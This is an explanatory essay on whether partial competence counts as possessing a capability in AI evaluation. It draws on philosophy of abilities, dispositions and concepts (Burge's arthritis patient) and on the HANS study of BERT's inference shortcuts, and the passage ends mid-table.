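# Whether partial competence counts as possessing a capability in AI evaluation

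## What it means to credit a system with a capability

Partial competence means succeeding at a skill in some cases, under some conditions or on some attempts, and failing in others that the same description of the skill covers. For example, a woman might swim well in a calm pool but drown in surf. Her swimming teacher would say she can swim and a lifeguard on an ocean beach would say she can't, even though the two could agree on every fact about what happens when she gets into water.

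People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems want to know whether a system has a capability, meaning what it is able to do rather than what it does on one occasion. They have a record of right and wrong answers, usually from a benchmark, which is a set of test items with a rule for scoring them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that people care whether a system can do mathematics because filing taxes and pricing insurance depend on it. The score matters only as evidence of the capability. When the record is mixed, someone has to decide whether the system has the capability despite its wrong answers.

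### Three kinds of partial competence

Suppose the swimmer learned only breaststroke and front crawl. Swimming also includes backstroke, so her competence doesn't cover every case. Her competence is partial in a different way if she attempts strokes she knows in surf and fails because the conditions are harder. Or she might succeed on only some attempts under the same conditions, crossing the same calm lake on three of the five days she tries.

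A language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) can fall short in several ways. It may solve algebra problems but fail at geometry. It may solve a problem but fail the same problem when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. It may also answer a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

These kinds of failure are not sharply distinct. A coach who counts surf swimming as a separate skill will see a gap in coverage where others see hard conditions, and the two failures on the lake may have had a cause, such as a current, that nobody noted. Still, each kind of failure requires a different correction to "she can swim": a list of strokes, a phrase like "in calm water", or a success rate.

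Philosophers have studied similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a tennis player who can serve only in light wind, on a well-kept court, with nothing to distract her. Simon Kittle calls such an ability "local", in contrast to a "global" ability, which its owner can exercise across a wide range of circumstances. Most abilities lie somewhere between the two.

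Two standard examples show that a single attempt is weak evidence for or against an ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime does not have the ability to hit it. A good golfer who misses an easy putt, however, presumably did have the ability to sink it. Kenny also noticed that a person can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but cannot pick a red card on request, even though about half of the picks will be red. Similarly, a score of 50 percent on a test with yes-or-no questions may reflect no competence at all.

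### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Most later discussion relies on this distinction. Chomsky's theory described an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue. Performance would directly reflect competence only for such a speaker. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the rules a speaker has mastered from flawed data.

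Chomsky called memory limits and similar factors "grammatically irrelevant conditions". A memory failure can excuse a garbled sentence only if we have already decided that memory is not part of grammar. Testers make the same kind of decision when they separate what they are testing from background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the time allowed and the tools available.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it does not presuppose human knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the material, and one who knows it can fail out of anxiety. Success and failure are therefore both defeasible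 evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers mostly attend to the first possibility and neglect the second, whereas fair comparison requires considering both, as Firestone had urged in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) now teach students in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, that a single test result, whether a pass or a fail, does not settle whether a system has a capacity.

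In machines, the equivalent of cheating is often a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the usual test items without being the skill the test is meant to measure. Memorisation can have the same effect. A program with an enormous table of sums would pass many arithmetic tests, but Millière and Rathkopf deny that it would be competent at addition, because it could not answer any sum missing from the table. They also say that a program with a general method for adding would be competent even if no human adds that way.

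A system may have a capability and still fail a test of it, as an anxious student might. Hu and Frank's experiment on grammar gives an example. They tested whether language models track subject-verb agreement in two ways. One was to show the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, 1 or 2. The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. The question also required the model to judge grammar explicitly, and some models failed at that even though they assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

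Researchers disagree about how far such excuses may go. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at letter-pattern analogy puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell found that scores dropped when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models of that time did badly without a tool for running code. More scores of the same kind will not settle whether counting is part of the skill or a separate obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf would look inside the system to see whether the failure comes from the same parts and operations that explain its successes. If not, they would treat the demand, in this case counting, as external to the competence.

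### Dispositions and what can mask them

The philosophy of dispositions gives a precise form to the idea that a capability can be present without showing. A disposition is a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks. The obvious analysis is that a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck.

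A glass packed in foam does not break when struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever. Philosophers call this masking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes both masking and the reverse case, mimicking. In its example of mimicking, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot hates the sound so much that he tears the dish apart. The dish breaks whenever someone strikes it, but it is not fragile. Foam hides the glass's fragility roughly as anxiety hides what the student knows, and the dish is like the cheat, who seems to know the answers but doesn't.

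Several philosophers hold that abilities are dispositions, or are very like them. On this view, a person can swim if they are disposed to swim when they try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a version for machines from earlier philosophical work, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

Some philosophers object to describing such cases as masking. David Lewis preferred to specify the conditions. The glass packed in foam is disposed to break when struck without the packing, and one may then deny that it is disposed to break when struck with the packing in place. Similarly, if a language model solves a problem under one prompt and fails under another, we can say either "it can do this, and the second prompt masks it" or "it can do this under the first prompt". Both descriptions fit the same test results, but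 the word "mask" suggests that the obstacle is incidental and might be removed. Randolph Clarke raised a related doubt about people. If an obstacle would stop me whenever I tried to do something, and I have no control over whether it is there, then in one ordinary sense I am unable to do it, even if I keep the general capacity.

Part of the answer to Clarke is to separate general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball, has the specific ability to serve because every requirement is in place. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she still has the general ability but not the specific one. This distinction is independent of Kittle's. A player who can serve only in still air has an ability that is both narrow and general, since she keeps it even on a windy day.

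What an AI system can do often depends on the software around it. A language model may be unable to check a calculation by itself but able to do so when a surrounding program lets it run code. Van Duijn and colleagues ask what the unit of analysis is, because a capacity missing from the bare model may appear in the larger system of model, tools and stored notes. A test of that larger system therefore doesn't establish that the model alone has the capability.

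### Tests, scores and construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, observes that the items in any test are a sample from a much larger set that the testers could have used. How they choose the sample affects what a score can predict. For instance, mathematics competitions that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on their problems would not predict success with larger numbers. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3 percent used only readily available datasets, and 17.1 percent used some random sampling from a defined range of tasks.

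An ordinary test uses items similar to those the system usually meets. An adversarial test uses items that a person or a search picked because the system is likely to fail them. In an expert test, people with special knowledge of the skill or the system set the items or judge the results. A test can be both expert and adversarial if the expert uses that knowledge to look for failures. For the swimmer, an ordinary test is twenty lengths of the pool she trains in. An adversarial test is a swim along the stretch of coast where she is most likely to go under. In an expert test, the expert might be able to judge her ability just by watching her breathing.

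Ordinary tests usually yield an average score, the share of items the system gets right. If the sample is fair, the average estimates the chance of success on the next item of the same kind. A worst-case score is the lowest result anywhere within a stated range of items or conditions. Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly, but then fails on a harmless rewording of one of those 950. The average is still about 95 percent. If the range includes all harmless rewordings and a wrong answer counts as zero, the worst-case score is zero. Both scores can be accurate because a system that usually succeeds can still fail on some items.

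An average score of 60 percent could come from a system that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks, or from one that solves every task on 60 percent of tries. These are different kinds of partial competence, and only repeated trials on the same task can distinguish them. Repeated trials measure reliability, which is how often the system succeeds when it faces the same task, or the same kind of task, again. Searching for worst-case failures can prove that they exist, but not show how often they would occur in ordinary use. If the search finds no failures, it may not have been thorough enough.

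Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues write that if an intelligence test has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

In their review, 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of what the benchmarks measured. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Two tests of reasoning ought to rank the models in much the same order, and to agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a test of knowledge. But for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings often agreed about as well across different capabilities as within one. That might mean that the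 tests measure the same thing under several names, or only that strong models tend to be strong at everything. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranked models more as the reasoning tests did than as the other bias tests did, so a high score on BBQ may be evidence of reasoning.

Low construct validity makes partial competence harder to judge. A system that passes an ordinary test but fails an adversarial one may have the skill with some gaps, or it may lack the skill and have passed the ordinary test by some other means.

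### Five answers

On the strictest view, "she can swim" is true only if she has fully mastered swimming. People swim in surf, so by this standard a woman who would drown there cannot yet swim, however well she does in a pool.

A more lenient answer sets a threshold. Romy Jaster's account of ability, as simplified in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires a person to succeed in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do the thing. The swimmer counts as able to swim if calm water makes up enough of those situations.

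Others would drop the yes-or-no question and treat capability as a matter of degree, so that the woman swims better than a beginner but worse than a lifeguard. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman built a theory of dispositions on such comparisons. In their theory, one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of cases.

Another possibility is that a claim about a capability is incomplete until it states the conditions. If a swimmer can manage calm water but not surf, "she can swim in calm water" is true and "she can swim in surf" is false, but "she can swim" is neither true nor false on its own.

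On the last answer, the standard depends on what the claim is for. The same swimming record may be good enough for a pool party but disqualify her from a job as a beach lifeguard. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* gives a similar example from AI, where a system's ability to classify things has a different significance in a hospital or criminal court than in a film recommendation service.

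## The patient who thought arthritis could be in the thigh

The strict answer requires full mastery. Applied to concepts, it implies that a person who misunderstands what arthritis is cannot have thoughts about arthritis. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued against this view using the example of an imaginary patient. According to Greenberg's *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (2007), Burge's argument has convinced most philosophers that people can think with concepts they do not fully grasp.

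### Burge's thought experiment

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who is rational, intelligent and a competent speaker of English. He has had arthritis for years, and most of what he believes about it is true. He thinks it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, that there are several kinds, and that having arthritis is better than having cancer of the liver. He also believes it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a fact the patient could have found in any dictionary. He is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

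Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. From birth until he reports his fear, he has the same body and the same pains, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. But the doctors, dictionary makers and informed laypeople around him use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. When he says "I have arthritis in the thigh", he is using the word as everyone else does, so his doctor has no reason to correct him.

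According to Burge, the man in this second community has no beliefs about arthritis. His word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, and neither does any other word he knows, so it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. Philosophers often call the concept he has instead "tharthritis". So two men who are the same on the inside believe different things, only because the people around them use a word differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this position social externalism, the view that the contents of our beliefs and intentions depend essentially on the norms of our social environment.

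The conversation with the real doctor matters most for partial competence. The patient can have a false belief about arthritis only if he has the concept. Burge relies here on how people ordinarily talk. We would say "he thought he had arthritis in his thigh", and we would still say that he knows he has it in his wrists. If he had no thoughts about arthritis, it would be hard to say what the doctor was correcting.

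The patient's mistake is one of competence, not a performance error of the kind Chomsky set aside. He isn't tired or distracted, and he would give the same wrong answer every day until someone corrected him. Greenberg points out that "having a concept" can mean either being able to have thoughts that involve the concept or mastering it, which is a matter of competence. The patient has the concept of arthritis in the first sense but not the second.

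### Does he have a different concept?

The main objection to Burge is that the patient has his own concept, which fits how he uses the word. He applies "arthritis" to ailments in both joints and thighs, so perhaps he means tharthritis in our community too. His belief about his thigh may then be true, and his only mistake is about what "arthritis" means in English.

Testers face a similar choice when a system gets some items wrong. They can say that it is making errors at the skill they had in mind, or that it is correctly doing something slightly different. Greenberg notes that when a young child persistently misuses a word, we sometimes decide that she is expressing a different concept from the adults', and sometimes that she has the adults' concept and is misusing the word.

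Burge's reply depends on how the patient takes the correction. If he had meant tharthritis, he would have had no reason to give up his belief. He could have told the doctor that they were using the word differently and that his thigh did have what he called arthritis. Instead he accepts that he was wrong about his illness. This is good but not conclusive evidence that he meant arthritis all along, because someone who had only learned a new use for the word might also stop saying that he had arthritis in his thigh.

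A further reply is that the concept of tharthritis, which is defined by the patient's own usage, does not fit his view of his own understanding. Even before the doctor speaks, he does not believe that he knows all about arthritis, and he expects doctors to know more. But if his concept were tharthritis, he would understand it perfectly.

The objection also has less force against someone whose understanding has gaps but no errors. Suppose another patient has no opinion on whether arthritis can affect the thigh. She doesn't misuse the word, so there is no misuse for a rival concept to fit. Nordby (2012) argues in *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* that cases of merely partial understanding escape the most influential objection to cases of incorrect understanding. But Nordby raises a new problem. Burge says that such a person has our concept because she is willing to defer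 to our community's understanding, while her twin in another community is not. Yet if someone showed both of them the same alternatives, they might defer to the same one. Nordby argues that Burge would then have to accept that they have the same concept.

### Deference to experts

Most people can wonder whether they have diabetes, or whether a chord is minor, without being able to say exactly what either one is. The usual explanation is that they defer to people who do know. Greenberg complains that philosophers tend to settle the matter with "hand-waving about deference" and then return to theories that assume full mastery.

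He finds no standard account of deference. It might only require belonging to a community and not insisting on your own usage against clear evidence. It might require intending to mean whatever the experts mean. Or it might be a tendency to change your usage when you notice that it differs from theirs.

A tendency to defer to an expert does not give a person the expert's competence. In Greenberg's example, someone who cannot reliably recognise jazz defers to a friend who can. The friend is often absent, may say nothing when present, can correct only what the other person says aloud, and may be tired and get it wrong. So deferring to the friend does not make the person good at telling jazz from other music. If having the concept of jazz required a disposition to identify jazz correctly, deferring would not be enough. A philosopher could say instead that deference is a separate way of having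 a concept, but would then have to explain what the expert and the deferring listener have in common.

People also seem to think with concepts they have not mastered even when they defer to nobody. Judges who knew no economic theory arguably reasoned about expected utility when they asked whether a precaution was worth its cost. Isaac Newton had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular mathematical series, but his best attempts to explain what a limit is were confused, and nobody else alive at the time could have corrected him.

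Greenberg tentatively proposes that having a concept is, at least in part, being responsible to certain standards. The patient is wrong about his thigh because the standard for "arthritis" applies to him, whether or not he is disposed to meet it. On this view, deference is only one way of coming under a standard. Cappelen and Deutsch reject the usual explanation more firmly in *Reference Without Deference*, arguing that sharing content with other speakers does not depend on deference at all.

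Some critics doubt that the idea of thinking with a half-understood concept makes sense. Abath (2020), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, quotes Kent Bach, who said he had no idea what it would be. Abath also reports a worry, which Åsa Wikforss has considered, that using a concept seems to be the same as grasping it, in which case no one could use a concept without grasping it.

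Wikforss separates two claims. The first is that people can have a concept without being fully competent users of it, because they defer to other speakers or to the world. The second is that people can have a concept without being able to explain it properly. She finds the second claim plausible, and Newton is a good example of someone who could use a concept but not explain it. (Researchers have reported the opposite pattern in language models, which can define a concept correctly but misapply it, and call this potemkin understanding.) Wikforss is more doubtful that people can have concepts they cannot use competently. Anyone who claims this would have to explain exactly how deference makes it possible. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the idea that concepts capture how things look from the thinker's point of view.

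Abath suggests asking whether the patient knows what arthritis is instead of whether he understands the concept. In English, that kind of knowledge comes in degrees. "He knows in part what arthritis is" is a normal sentence, but "he knows in part that Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*" is not. So the patient knows in part what arthritis is, and someone with only true beliefs about it knows more than he does. This avoids a forced yes or no, but a tester with a mixed set of answers would still have to decide how to weigh one false belief against ten true ones.

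### Peacocke's possession conditions

In Christopher Peacocke's theory, each concept has a possession condition, which states what a thinker must be like to grasp the concept fully. This condition also makes the concept the one it is. Typically, the thinker must find certain steps of reasoning "primitively compelling", meaning compelling in themselves rather than because they follow from something else she accepts. For the word "if", the obvious candidate is modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude Q from P and "if P, then Q". Besson explains that, on many accounts, rules like this fix what "if" means.

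Burge's patient looks like a counterexample, since he has the concept of arthritis without mastering it. Peacocke accepts this and adds a second, much weaker set of conditions for correctly describing someone as having a belief that involves a concept. Abath quotes Peacocke's conditions for red, which someone blind from birth could meet. The person must be willing to sincerely assert some sentence containing the word "red", know roughly what kind of word it is (a colour word, for example), and defer to other speakers in using it.

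Verdejo and de Donato Rodríguez (2015), in *Partial Understanding and Concept Possession*, argue that any theory that defines concepts by possession conditions faces a dilemma. If the conditions are loose enough for people who partly misunderstand a concept to meet them, they no longer define the concept. For instance, if both the doctor and the patient satisfy the conditions for arthritis, it is hard to see how those conditions could separate arthritis from tharthritis. If the conditions are strict enough to exclude the patient, the theory leaves out a great deal of ordinary thought, so they conclude that it is not general enough.

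Peacocke chose strict conditions and left the patient's case to the weaker set, which Abath says he did not develop. This gap is serious if the theory is meant to account for what people think. It matters less to an examiner who only wants to certify that doctors have mastered the concept of arthritis, since a condition that the patient fails would suit that purpose.

### The expert who rejects an elementary inference

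The patient's mistake is easy to put down to ignorance, but Timothy Williamson described people in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) who are not ignorant and who reject something far more basic. Rattan and Wikforss recount his examples in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, and two of them concern the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen".

Peter is a logician who holds that "Every F is a G" implies that at least one F exists. He has also come to believe, from spending too much time online, that there are no vixens, so he doubts the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". Stephen doesn't accept it either, because he thinks that "vixen" is vague and that sentences containing vague words are neither true nor false. Both have odd theories, but it would be strange to tell either of them to look up "vixen" or "every".

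Williamson's real-life example is the logician Vann McGee, who published an argument against modus ponens in 1985. His best-known case is the 1980 American presidential election. Shortly before the vote, Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But anyone who had read the polls would have said that if Reagan didn't win, Carter would.

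Most logicians still accept modus ponens, but even if McGee is wrong about it, he plainly understands "if". Williamson points out that McGee publishes on conditionals in the best journals and does not defer to any higher authority on them. McGee's grasp of the concept therefore does not depend on someone who understands it better. Williamson concludes that understanding a word requires full participation in the social practice of using it, but never requires accepting any particular sentence or inference.

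Rattan and Wikforss agree that Williamson's examples refute the claim that everyone who understands a word must accept certain sentences, but they deny that this separates understanding from belief. They suggest that perhaps only full understanding requires assent, so an expert who is deeply wrong understands incompletely. They admit that this description of experts is not wholly intuitive, and in McGee's case it does sound like a way to save the theory. They see more promise in a holistic view, on which understanding limits what a person can believe overall without requiring any single belief. In a separate reply to Williamson, Wikforss also gives up the claim that understanding requires accepting particular sentences, but insists that some constitutive link to belief remains.

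Suppose a test of English included the question "Is every vixen a vixen?" Peter and Stephen would get it wrong. A learner who had never seen the word "vixen" would get it right, because every sentence of that form looks true whatever the noun means. So no single item can be decisive, however elementary. A wrong answer may still be strong evidence that someone doesn't understand the sentence, since most people who reject it will not have Stephen's reasons. To find out whether someone does, a tester would have to ask more questions, which Stephen could answer by explaining his theory of vagueness and saying which other sentences he would reject because of it.

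Greenberg cites experiments in which most people fail to draw certain standard inferences with "if". They do not reliably see that "if P, then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false. We say that they reason badly about conditionals, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept.

A language model that rejects modus ponens could in principle be in McGee's position, but this tolerance applies only if a tester finds something like McGee's argument in its other answers. If the error comes and goes with the wording of the question, it doesn't reflect a theory like his.

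### Can a language model borrow a concept?

A language model learns from text written by people who know what arthritis is, and by people like Burge's patient. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that words learned this way can keep their ordinary reference. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, explain the argument with a girl called Lucy, who first learns of Peano from an unreliable website that says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano (the proof was Gödel's), even though she has no true beliefs about him. She can refer to him because she got his name from people who already used it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words can refer for the same reason, since its training text consists of words that people have used meaningfully.

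Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from people who use it for the emperor, but he isn't talking about the emperor. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no suitable intentions, because training rewards them only for predicting the next piece of text. They add that a model gives "bat" the same numerical code whether the text is about animals or cricket. This point is weak, because the model then combines that code with information from the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen think that if any intention is necessary, it is only a "lightweight" one to be part of a linguistic community, and they know of no clear argument that a model could not have it.

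Another approach is to consider what the system is for. A program whose only function is to continue text succeeds if it produces likely next words, even if what they say about joints is false. A chatbot that advises patients succeeds only if it is right about their illnesses, so it has a use for information about joints as well as about words. If such a chatbot told a user that the pain in her thigh could be arthritis, accepted a doctor's correction, and then used the word properly, it would have done what Burge's patient did. Companies now train most language models further to answer questions and carry out tasks, so few of the systems that people use are pure text predictors.

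Accepting a correction counts as deference only if the system is selective about whose corrections it accepts. The patient accepts his doctor's correction, but he presumably wouldn't believe a stranger who told him that arthritis affects the hair. A chatbot that agreed with both of them would use "arthritis" the way the last speaker did, whether or not that speaker was an expert.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that present language models are competent with a more basic concept, that of a sentence being true in English. The argument begins with Michael Dummett's idea that someone could sort final chess positions into wins and other results without knowing that players are trying to win. That person would not be competent with the concept of winning at chess, because competence includes knowing what the concept is for. On this account, the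 concept of truth is for regulating what we assert, and a competent speaker knows how to use it to say true things and avoid false ones.

Almotahari thinks that regulating one's assertions in this way means being disposed to get things right for the listener, which is a form of respect. In a joint activity such as conversation, we owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. Yet we owe language models no such respect. If I walk away while you are mid-sentence, I owe you an explanation or an apology, but nobody owes a chatbot one for closing the browser tab. Almotahari infers that language models do not respect us in this way, and so cannot regulate their assertions as competence with truth requires.

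People can know how to do something they are unable to do. A violinist with an injured hand may still know how to play the Kreutzer Sonata. This is a case of masking, and Almotahari accepts that it complicates the argument. But the violinist could play if the injury were gone, whereas a language model would need something it does not have, a vulnerability that would make it possible to wrong it. Almotahari therefore concludes that the model's competence is missing, not masked.

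In a footnote, Almotahari compares language models with Burge's patient. Neither is competent with the relevant concept, but the patient belongs to a linguistic community and so can still have thoughts about arthritis. If language models cannot take part in cooperative conversation, they do not belong to such a community and cannot borrow concepts from one.

Almotahari offers this as a challenge to people who credit models with knowledge of meaning, not as a proof. The step from respect to knowledge is the easiest to question. Almotahari grants that a human bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, still knows how truth ought to govern assertion. If people can have that knowledge without caring, a model's lack of respect does not by itself show that it lacks the knowledge. Almotahari could answer that the bullshitter is at least capable of respect. The disagreement would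 then be about whether knowing the rules of honest talk requires a capacity to care about other people, and a model's score on a test of true and false sentences would not settle that.

Burge's verdict may not carry over to machines, because it depends on our habits of describing people, whose errors tend to fall into familiar patterns. Someone who can talk sensibly about arthritis in his wrists and ankles can usually do many related things. The abstract of the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* describes the successes and failures of current models as unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, ten good answers about joints from a model are weaker evidence about the eleventh than ten from a person.

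### Having a concept and being good at using it

Suppose the doctor gives the patient a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. Nine are about joints, symptoms and kinds of arthritis, and he gets them right. The tenth asks whether arthritis can occur in the thigh, and he says yes, so he scores nine. His counterpart in the other community takes a quiz with the same words, gives the same answers and scores ten, because "yes" is correct there. The two men would say exactly the same things, but they get different marks because they have different concepts.

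The patient and the doctor share the concept of arthritis, but the patient lacks the doctor's skill in diagnosing it. Likewise, the listener who can't recognise jazz can still wonder whether a record is jazz. Conversely, Greenberg notes that a person might be able to tell instances of a property from other things without grasping the concept. For example, someone could learn to pick out X-rays of arthritic hands by their look alone, without knowing that they showed a disease.

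Having a concept requires at least a little understanding. Greenberg thinks it plausible that even a person who defers to experts must know roughly what kind of thing the word refers to. Someone who thought arthritis was a kind of pasta would probably not have the concept. Above that minimum, the concept determines what a person's answers are about, and therefore which of them are mistakes, but not how many mistakes the person will make.

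A hospital choosing a chatbot to advise patients could therefore accept Burge's argument and still not know whether to use the chatbot. If the chatbot says that arthritis can occur in the thigh, the argument may give the hospital a reason to call this a mistake about arthritis rather than a correct statement about tharthritis. The hospital would still have to test the chatbot with questions about where arthritis can occur to learn how often it makes such mistakes.

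## A language model that judged inference by shared words

In 2018 researchers at Google released BERT, a language model that had learned English by filling in missing words in a large body of text. Other researchers could then fine-tune it, or train it a little further on examples of a particular task. One popular task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis).

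Most people who worked on this task used MNLI, which has about 393,000 sentence pairs for training. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis that an online worker wrote to go with it. The model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". After fine-tuning, BERT got 84 percent of the test pairs right, one of the best results at the time.

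McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that some of these answers did not depend on grammar. The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor". A program could get this right just by checking that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. But it would wrongly give the same answer if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge".

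### Three shortcuts

McCoy and colleagues described three shortcuts that a model might learn from MNLI. The broadest is to accept any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. This fails when the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors".

The subsequence shortcut is to accept any hypothesis that appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words. It fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced", which contains "the lawyer danced" although it was the senator who danced.

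The constituent shortcut is narrower still, accepting a hypothesis only if it forms a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It wrongly accepts "The actor slept" as following from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

MNLI's training data favored these rules. In 2,419 of its training pairs, all the words of the hypothesis came from the premise, and in 2,158 of those the hypothesis followed from the premise. About half of the 261 exceptions had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by learning another shortcut, about negation, without ever learning that word order matters.

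To find out what BERT had learned, McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS. Its 30 templates each produce 1,000 sentence pairs. A shortcut gives the right answer on pairs from half the templates and the wrong answer on the rest. They chose nouns that could sensibly be either the subject or the object of the verbs. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read.

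When the shortcuts gave the right answer, BERT was right on 95 percent of the word-overlap pairs, 99 percent of the subsequence pairs and 98 percent of the constituent pairs. When they gave the wrong answer, it was right on 16, 4 and 16 percent. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, because the only choice in HANS is whether or not the hypothesis follows. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

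HANS is harder than MNLI, but difficulty alone would not explain why BERT was almost always right when the hypothesis followed and almost always wrong when it did not. Online workers averaged 76 percent on a sample of HANS, compared with 92 percent on MNLI in an earlier study, though three linguists who had never heard of HANS averaged 97 percent. The workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75 percent) or not (77 percent).

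BERT did not always apply the shortcuts. It correctly rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from a clause after a word like "if" or "unless", and 39 percent of hypotheses like "The actor saw the doctor" when the premise was "The actor and the doctor saw the artist".

The shortcuts also cannot account for most of BERT's score on MNLI, because in their strict form they apply to only 0.6 percent of the training pairs. BERT must have answered most of the test in some other way, perhaps by using looser versions of the same rules or other cues, and perhaps partly by understanding the sentences. Other researchers had already found that a model can do far better than chance on such tests without seeing the premise. HANS therefore showed that BERT got a particular kind of case wrong, but not how it handled the rest.

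How badly BERT failed depended partly on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the small component that chooses the answer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary MNLI pairs. On pairs with subject and object swapped, they scored from 0 to 66 percent, and nobody could have identified the better versions from their MNLI scores.

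*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the versions also differed internally. One group used grammatical information, while another treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. The paper cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible settings, which suggests that they learned different solutions to the same training task.

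### A few hundred extra examples

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had already shown that adding 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to BERT's training set could remove the failure. BERT's score on HANS then rounded to 100 percent, but it might have learned only the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the training, BERT did well on some of the omitted ones and got 0 percent on others.

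Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples to test two explanations. One was that BERT had never learned the grammar it needed, in which case it should need many examples of each construction. The other was that BERT had learned the grammar in its original training but that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use it, in which case a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on the others.

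The researchers swapped the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For instance, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the second as not following from the first. They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs, added each set to the MNLI training data and fine-tuned BERT again. The table gives average accuracy in percent without the extra pairs and with the largest set.

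| Test pairs | Without extra pairs | With 1,215 extra pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 84 | 84 |
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 |
| Misleading prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 41 | 89 |
| Misleading relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 33 | 83 |
| Misleading passive | 1 | 13 |
| Subsequence shortcut wrong | 5 | 23 |
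| Constituent shortcut wrong | 13 | 18 |
| Word-overlap shortcut right | 96 | 77 |

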